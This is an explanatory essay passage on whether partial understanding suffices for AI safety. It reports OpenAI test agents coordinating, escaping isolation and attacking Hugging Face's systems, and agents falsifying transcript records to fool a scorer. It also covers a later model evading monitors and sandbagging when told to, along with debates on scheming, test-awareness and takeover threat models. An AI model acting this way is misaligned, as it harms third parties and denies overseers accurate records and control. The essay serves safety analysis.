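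According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident combined unexpected cooperation between agents, unknown flaws in supporting software, and indirect routes to the internet. This fits the pattern Perrow described, since problems that looked manageable one at a time combined in a way nobody had planned for. OpenAI could have made the combination less likely by removing the impossible tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to give up. Either change would have required a better understanding of the test, but not of the model's circuits.

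Staff also had warnings, which the table sets out from OpenAI's two accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July problem did not know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the test and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
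| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the shared service, which had broken down | Staff rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the test and connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

The attack took place between the last two of these dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) called this a failure both to see warnings and to act on them. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was itself a major warning and might be the last one people get.

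### What stopped the attack, and what might have prevented it

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of the agents had already stopped running the day before, including those that had been coordinating the attack, and METR does not know why. OpenAI's alert came six days later. OpenAI's knowledge of its models therefore did little to limit the harm to Hugging Face. The extent of that harm depended on Hugging Face's own defences and perhaps on luck.

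OpenAI thinks safeguards it already had would have made a large difference. It had left some of them off to measure the models' full capabilities. In a later experiment, the instructions and surrounding software that it gives to customers made agents less likely to attack infrastructure, in some cases at least 100 times less likely. OpenAI also had monitors, AI systems that check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, but it had not connected them to this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

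This last claim is plausible because many agents described in plain words what they were doing. But it comes from OpenAI, which improved its monitoring after learning what to look for, and METR did not examine the safeguards. An alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

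The records that monitors rely on may be incomplete too. METR found agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples it saw were small, and the agents seemed to be preparing to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs its own monitors read, but METR reports altered results in the transcripts it received. The agents did not seem to disguise their reasoning, which made them much easier to investigate.

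Stronger ordinary containment could have prevented the attack. But fixing the known flaws was not enough, because the agents found a new way out one day after the tests resumed. In designing its new layers of protection, OpenAI has to consider what agents can do together as well as alone.

A deeper understanding of the model might also have helped. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and shared information without permission. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. If staff had known this in June, they would have had good reason to doubt that the agents would stay apart. But OpenAI learned it by reading the agents' reasoning and actions, without tracing the computations that produced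 them.

Someone who thinks safety needs deep understanding could reply that OpenAI still has only a likely explanation, so it cannot be sure that new training will remove the cause. According to The Decoder, the questions METR had earlier published for investigations of this kind include whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would deal with its causes. METR and OpenAI agreed on a scope for the Hugging Face investigation that excluded both questions, so no independent investigator has yet answered them.

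### When written reasoning reveals less

OpenAI responded to the break-in by monitoring written reasoning much more widely, but its next model was harder to monitor this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, says Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. It is also less likely to write down anything incriminating. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

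When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that asked for evasion. It found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text, so it thinks the danger may be mostly confined to tasks a model can do with little written reasoning.

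OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Such a fall is hard to interpret when the model has also become harder to monitor. If a model misbehaves M times and a monitor catches a share d of those cases, the number of correct flags is:

F = M × d

Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor flags 80 of those cases. If the monitor flags only 40 cases for a newer model, that model may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80 per cent, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40 per cent. The number of flags is not enough to tell which happened.

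OpenAI has other evidence that Astra has improved. After the break-in, it built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards in customers' versions, Sol went beyond its target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. This kind of failure is harder for a model to hide by leaving things out of its reasoning, because the model would still have to act. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a perfect score in its tests until researchers suppressed some of its ability to recognise that it was being tested.

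OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its written reasoning. Probes are one candidate, but in the sandbagging contest a habit of using double negatives was enough to make them give wrong results.

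## Whether lessons from other technologies carry over to AI

People made boilers, anaesthetics and airliners safer without fully understanding them because they had other advantages, such as being able to survive failures and study them. If AI lacks those advantages, the same amount of understanding may not be enough. *IABIED book review*, an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an "outside view" that treats advanced AI as one more powerful technology, like the internet or nuclear energy. A commenter objected that this only picks an analogy and labels it the outside view. This objection also applies to analogies that make AI look dangerous. It is more useful to ask what made partial understanding enough for an older technology, and whether AI has the same advantage.

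### Room to learn from failure

Engineers usually improve a design by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argues that people will probably survive advanced AI if this loop works, so researchers should concentrate on the ways it could break. Two well-known possibilities are that AI's abilities might jump suddenly, so that the first system after the jump has to work the first time, and that a model might behave well to deceive its developers. Wentworth thinks several less dramatic problems are more likely to break the loop.

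People training an AI can hide a problem without fixing it. Suppose a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. They may fix some errors, but they can also make the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers have the same trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training on human ratings has this effect on AI. Raters reward answers that look good, which also rewards any fault they regularly overlook. This can happen even with weak models, because it doesn't require deliberate deception.

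People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. It works perfectly and he shares the plans, but he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. Using it to generate power would not reveal this. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but the damage to people's health appeared only after decades of widespread use.

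Most known AI failures have been visible and survivable. Researchers noticed that a paper label could make CLIP misclassify an apple, and Hugging Face detected the agents that broke into its systems. This is good evidence that developers can learn from many of today's failures. It is weaker evidence about hidden failures, because we only know about the ones somebody noticed. AI might already be causing a slow harm, like that of leaded petrol, that nobody has noticed yet.

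*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply from October 2025, defends only the claim that iteration is not certain to fail. It imagines very cautious developers who start with a model that mostly accepts correction and try to make it accept correction fully. The essay puts the chance of disaster at 25 per cent from a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent from deception and 70 per cent from confusion about what the developers are aiming for. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is:

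0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

The essay offers these numbers as tentative guesses, and the result depends on the assumption that the three dangers are independent. If they always affected the same projects, the chance of success would be 30 per cent, but if they tended to affect different ones, it could be close to zero. Even this defence of iteration therefore implies poor odds, and the essay calls trying to build a superintelligence this way reckless.

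### A system that may react to its inspectors

Unlike a bridge, a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control, compares this to the threat from insiders, such as staff who secretly work against their employer. He thinks AI developers can learn a lot from organisations' safeguards against insiders, but that the field has no systematic way to judge whether those safeguards are enough.

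Behaviour can still be evidence of a system's goals. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* gives the example of an observer who suspects that beavers build dams to stop the sound of running water. The observer could test this by playing the sound through a loudspeaker and seeing whether a beaver tries to build a dam over it. Unlike a beaver, though, a model might know that it is in an experiment. A commenter also argued that training can reward a model for seeming to search its own reasoning for faults, whether or not it does, and faking the search may be easier than doing it.

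Boaz Barak doubts that a model could keep up such a deception for long. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he expects companies to give AI systems more responsibility gradually, much as a person rises from intern to manager. A deceptive system would have to hide its intentions perfectly throughout, while still making mistakes in its other work. If it hid them on 99 per cent of occasions, and the occasions were independent, its chance of getting through 500 of them without a slip would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent.

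The real chance could be much higher. A model that has learned to hide one kind of plan may hide it every time, and a slip helps only if someone recognises it. Another participant in the discussion of Barak's post suggested that models might hide reliably above some level of ability, X, but be able to take over the world only at a much higher level, Y. Developers could then catch and study only the schemers below X, which are bad at hiding, and would have to hope that what they learned still applied at Y. Nobody knows where X and Y are, or whether X is below Y.

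### What high-reliability engineering presupposes

Safety engineers tend to think their methods apply to any technology. Feakins and colleagues want to rebuild safety cases for AI alignment on the methods engineers already use in aerospace, cars, nuclear power and chemicals. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI similarly said in 2021 that researchers worried about extinction were making a very dumb mistake by rejecting other professions' best practices. He later called for a written specification of AI's behaviour, hundreds of pages long.

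*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is an answer to Achiam from a physicist who now works on AI safety. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that can do the work of a highly capable person. From 2015 to 2021 the physicist worked at an engineering firm whose staff built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They relied on several practices:

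- They knew exactly what the device should do in every situation that mattered, and what temperatures, vibrations and other stresses it would meet.
- They had models that predicted the performance of the whole device from the properties of its components.
- They designed tests to produce many measurements, not just a pass or fail, so that any mismatch with the models would expose something the models had left out.

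The solar probe's instrument worked the first time, although nobody could test it in the Sun's atmosphere beforehand.

The physicist thinks engineers cannot apply these practices to AGI now. An AGI might be valuable because it could found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. But nobody could have written Bezos a specification in 1994 for running a modern cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. The physicist still considers the practices "the bare minimum" for AGI, because when AI systems first have a chance to seize power irreversibly, they will have to behave acceptably without a rehearsal, just as the instrument did. The specification might have to describe an AGI's motives instead of its actions, but the physicist doesn't know how anyone would write or test it.

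One objection is that people only need to specify what AI must not do, and that laws already do much of this. The physicist replies that nobody knows how to make an AGI reliably obey even a short list of prohibitions. If it follows the spirit of the rules, "don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of them, but if it follows only the letter, it will find loopholes.

That is a stronger objection to the case for a long rulebook than to two other suggestions from readers. One reader suggested Leveson's methods, in which engineers specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions that make them possible. If lightning would destroy a device, for example, they treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a hazard and design the system to prevent it. Another reader suggested a switch, isolated from all networks, that cuts power to a data centre. Engineers could make the switch very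 reliable without understanding the AI. Both suggestions are like fitting a relief valve to a boiler, and they depend on people knowing the main hazards. The switch also fails if nobody realises in time that it is needed, or if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere.

A third reader proposed making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of hacking 99.99 per cent of the time. The physicist compared this to designing a car for a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres an hour. The car may be 99.99 per cent reliable there but useless at high speed in cold rain. The physicist thinks engineers need a deep understanding of a system to predict how it will behave in conditions so different from the tests.

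The comparison is fair for an AGI running a company but less so for the narrow uses the reader had in mind, because a company can restrict those to controlled conditions, just as it can keep a car on an indoor track. The physicist predicts that companies will not hold back like this, because there is too much money in AI that can run businesses by itself. Another commenter noted that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, which makes it hard to persuade people that the approach will fail later.

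### Designs that change faster than their records

AI companies replace their models too quickly to rely on old service records as aircraft makers do. Barak describes METR's measurements as showing that the length of task AI can do roughly quadruples each year. If developers need d years to learn from a model's failures, the latest models will by then be able to do tasks longer by a factor of:

4ᵈ

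A six-month delay gives a factor of 2 in task length, and a two-year delay gives a factor of 16. Task length is only a rough guide to ability and does not measure danger directly, but it shows how far developers have to extrapolate from what they learn.

The best reply is that some lessons apply to new models too. Barak expects developers to find out which alignment methods keep working as models grow. He doesn't believe a method would work one day and fail completely after 16 more hours of training, as happens in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. The evidence so far is mixed. Chen and colleagues' fixes carried over to larger models, but OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning.

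Slower AI development might help a lot. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay about the dangers of superintelligence, thought an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work on nearly human-level AI before it became clearly superintelligent. The figure isn't based on data, but the reasoning fits the history of aviation, in which engineers had time to correct one generation of aircraft before relying on the next.

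### Reactors, space probes and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that controlling superintelligence would combine the worst difficulties of three other fields. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarises the comparison:

- Defects in a distant space probe often appear only after launch, when engineers can do much less about them.
- A nuclear reaction can grow faster than operators can respond, and the margin for error may be small.
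- Computer security has to withstand every odd case that an intelligent attacker might exploit. With superintelligence, the attacker could be the AI itself.

They conclude that people cannot meet this challenge with anything like their present knowledge and skill.

Kraus thinks the analogies are informative but do not support such a strong conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in their online material that some comparisons make AI look easier, then list ways it could be harder than nuclear weapons, which cannot copy or improve themselves. Kraus points out that this is just another analogy. Someone could answer that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas AI has developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. He wrote this in December 2025, and the answer became weaker after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

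The comparisons may also understate the risk from AI. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, notes in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a space agency that loses a Mars lander can try again, though it loses a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars. Nuclear scientists also know exactly how fast neutrons must multiply for a reaction to run away, but nobody knows the point at which an AI system becomes extremely dangerous. Knowing the threshold didn't prevent the Chernobyl accident, but it does give engineers something to measure and stay away from.

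Barak complains that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked or the ships that returned safely. He is right that a list of accidents cannot show how often such projects fail. But not all the successes support relying on partial understanding. The solar probe's instrument worked the first time because its engineers had detailed models of how it behaved, and AI developers have no such models of their systems.

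*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* restates the main argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book without the analogies, though it gives the argument much less weight than they do. The argument is that developers will train AI in situations where it can't cause a disaster, and nobody can predict how it will behave later, when it is far more capable and has far more options. This version depends on how much the earlier situations reveal about the later ones, not on whether AI resembles a reactor.

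### Whether there is only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it could succeed if it tried. They argue that every safeguard must therefore work the first time. Collier objects in *More Was Possible* (2025) that this assumes a sudden leap in ability, an assumption their book barely defends. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she thinks people will have more than one try. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a sudden leap. In a later exchange under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier said she had claimed only that gradual progress might save people.

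A reply to Barak's post distinguishes failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". The reply argues that even if AI moves gradually from the first kind to the second, people still have to apply what they learned from the first to the second. Barak answers that harmful tendencies would grow gradually too, and that people would see many failures of increasing size before one could kill everyone. He admits that people might explain those failures away.

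*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* gives the example of a nuclear bomb that someone fears is large enough to ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on, would not make the full-size test safe. Gradual steps do help if something measurable changes as the danger approaches, as neutron multiplication does in a reactor. Barak thinks a model's tendency to act covertly would be measurable in this way, but his critics expect the most capable scheming models to conceal it. So even if both sides agreed that AI will improve gradually, they would still disagree about whether people could see the danger growing.

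Developers could try to detect a misaligned model early and switch it off. Adler points out that the detection would have to work the first time it mattered. He is torn about this argument because he feels such a scheme ought to add some safety. It probably would, since developers can rehearse it on weaker models, though they couldn't be sure the rehearsals were realistic.

Barak asked his critics what evidence from current AI would change their expectations. One critic would accept either models that almost never fail current safety tests and don't refuse harmless requests, or a full human explanation of GPT-2 Small, a much smaller relative of GPT-2 XL. Developers have not achieved either.

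### What researchers can do with a model

AI is much easier to study than bridges or patients in one respect. Researchers can save a model, copy it, rerun it under slightly different conditions and change its internal activity. Kraus mentions a similar advantage when he criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for comparing AI training with evolution, since no engineer could pause evolution to check its progress, try a clever test and make changes. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* adds that developers could isolate a single copy, slow it down and arrange its surroundings so that it seems to the copy that no one is watching.

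Suppose researchers give 2,000 copies of a model the same task, but tell half of them that their monitor is switched off. Fifty of the copies that were told this misbehave, compared with twenty of the others. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, and the copies started out identical, so the message about the monitor is very probably the cause. Doctors can't run trials on identical patients, and even the large trial of blood-oxygen monitors was too small to determine whether the monitors saved lives. AI researchers could repeat their experiment a million times if they could afford the computing.

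But researchers can copy a model much more easily than they can copy the world it will work in. They may learn little about a situation from a million runs of one artificial test that leaves it out. A fault in a model's weights is also present in every copy, unlike a crack in one boiler, which doesn't weaken the boiler next door. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, hundreds of them took part.

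### Conditions that made partial understanding enough

The table lists conditions that helped people manage older technologies they only partly understood. The entries for present AI are based on experiments and incidents. The entries for much more capable systems are forecasts, and experts disagree about several of them.

| Condition | Where it helped | Present AI: evidence | Much more capable AI: forecast |
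|---|---|---|---|
| People notice failures and survive them | Boilers, anaesthesia | Mostly holds for known failures; nobody can count the hidden ones | Disputed; fails if the first serious failure is final |
| The system doesn't react to inspection | Boilers, bridges, aircraft | Holds only in part; some models recognise tests | Probably fails |
| People can say what harm to watch for | Oxygen levels under anaesthesia | Holds for well-defined faults, less for open-ended work | Harder as AI takes on tasks nobody has described |
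| A barrier limits the harm whatever the unknown part does | Relief valves | Holds in part; OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation | Doubtful if AI can find weaknesses that people miss |
| Designs change slowly enough for records to count | Airliners | Mostly fails; companies may replace models within months | Fails unless developers slow down |
| People can safely reproduce a failure | The Comet's water tank | Holds for many faults, often better than elsewhere | Holds for some faults, but not for a real takeover |
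| People act on warnings | Changes to boilers and the Comet | Holds sometimes; OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June 2026 | Depends on the people in charge |

A technology doesn't need to meet every condition. Anaesthetists had no barrier that could stop every drug from harming a patient, but they could spot warning signs and correct the problem within minutes. A boiler's relief valve works even if nobody is watching. AI developers might make up for a short service record with a strong barrier, as long as the barrier doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

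Some missing conditions are harder to make up for than others. If a model behaves differently when inspected, people may also fail to notice its failures, and the failures they reproduce in a laboratory may not be the ones that matter. Developers can do more about pace and warnings, since they decide when to release a model and whether to stop a test. The solar probe's engineers had no service record in the Sun's atmosphere and could not reproduce that environment on Earth, but they managed because they understood their instrument in detail.
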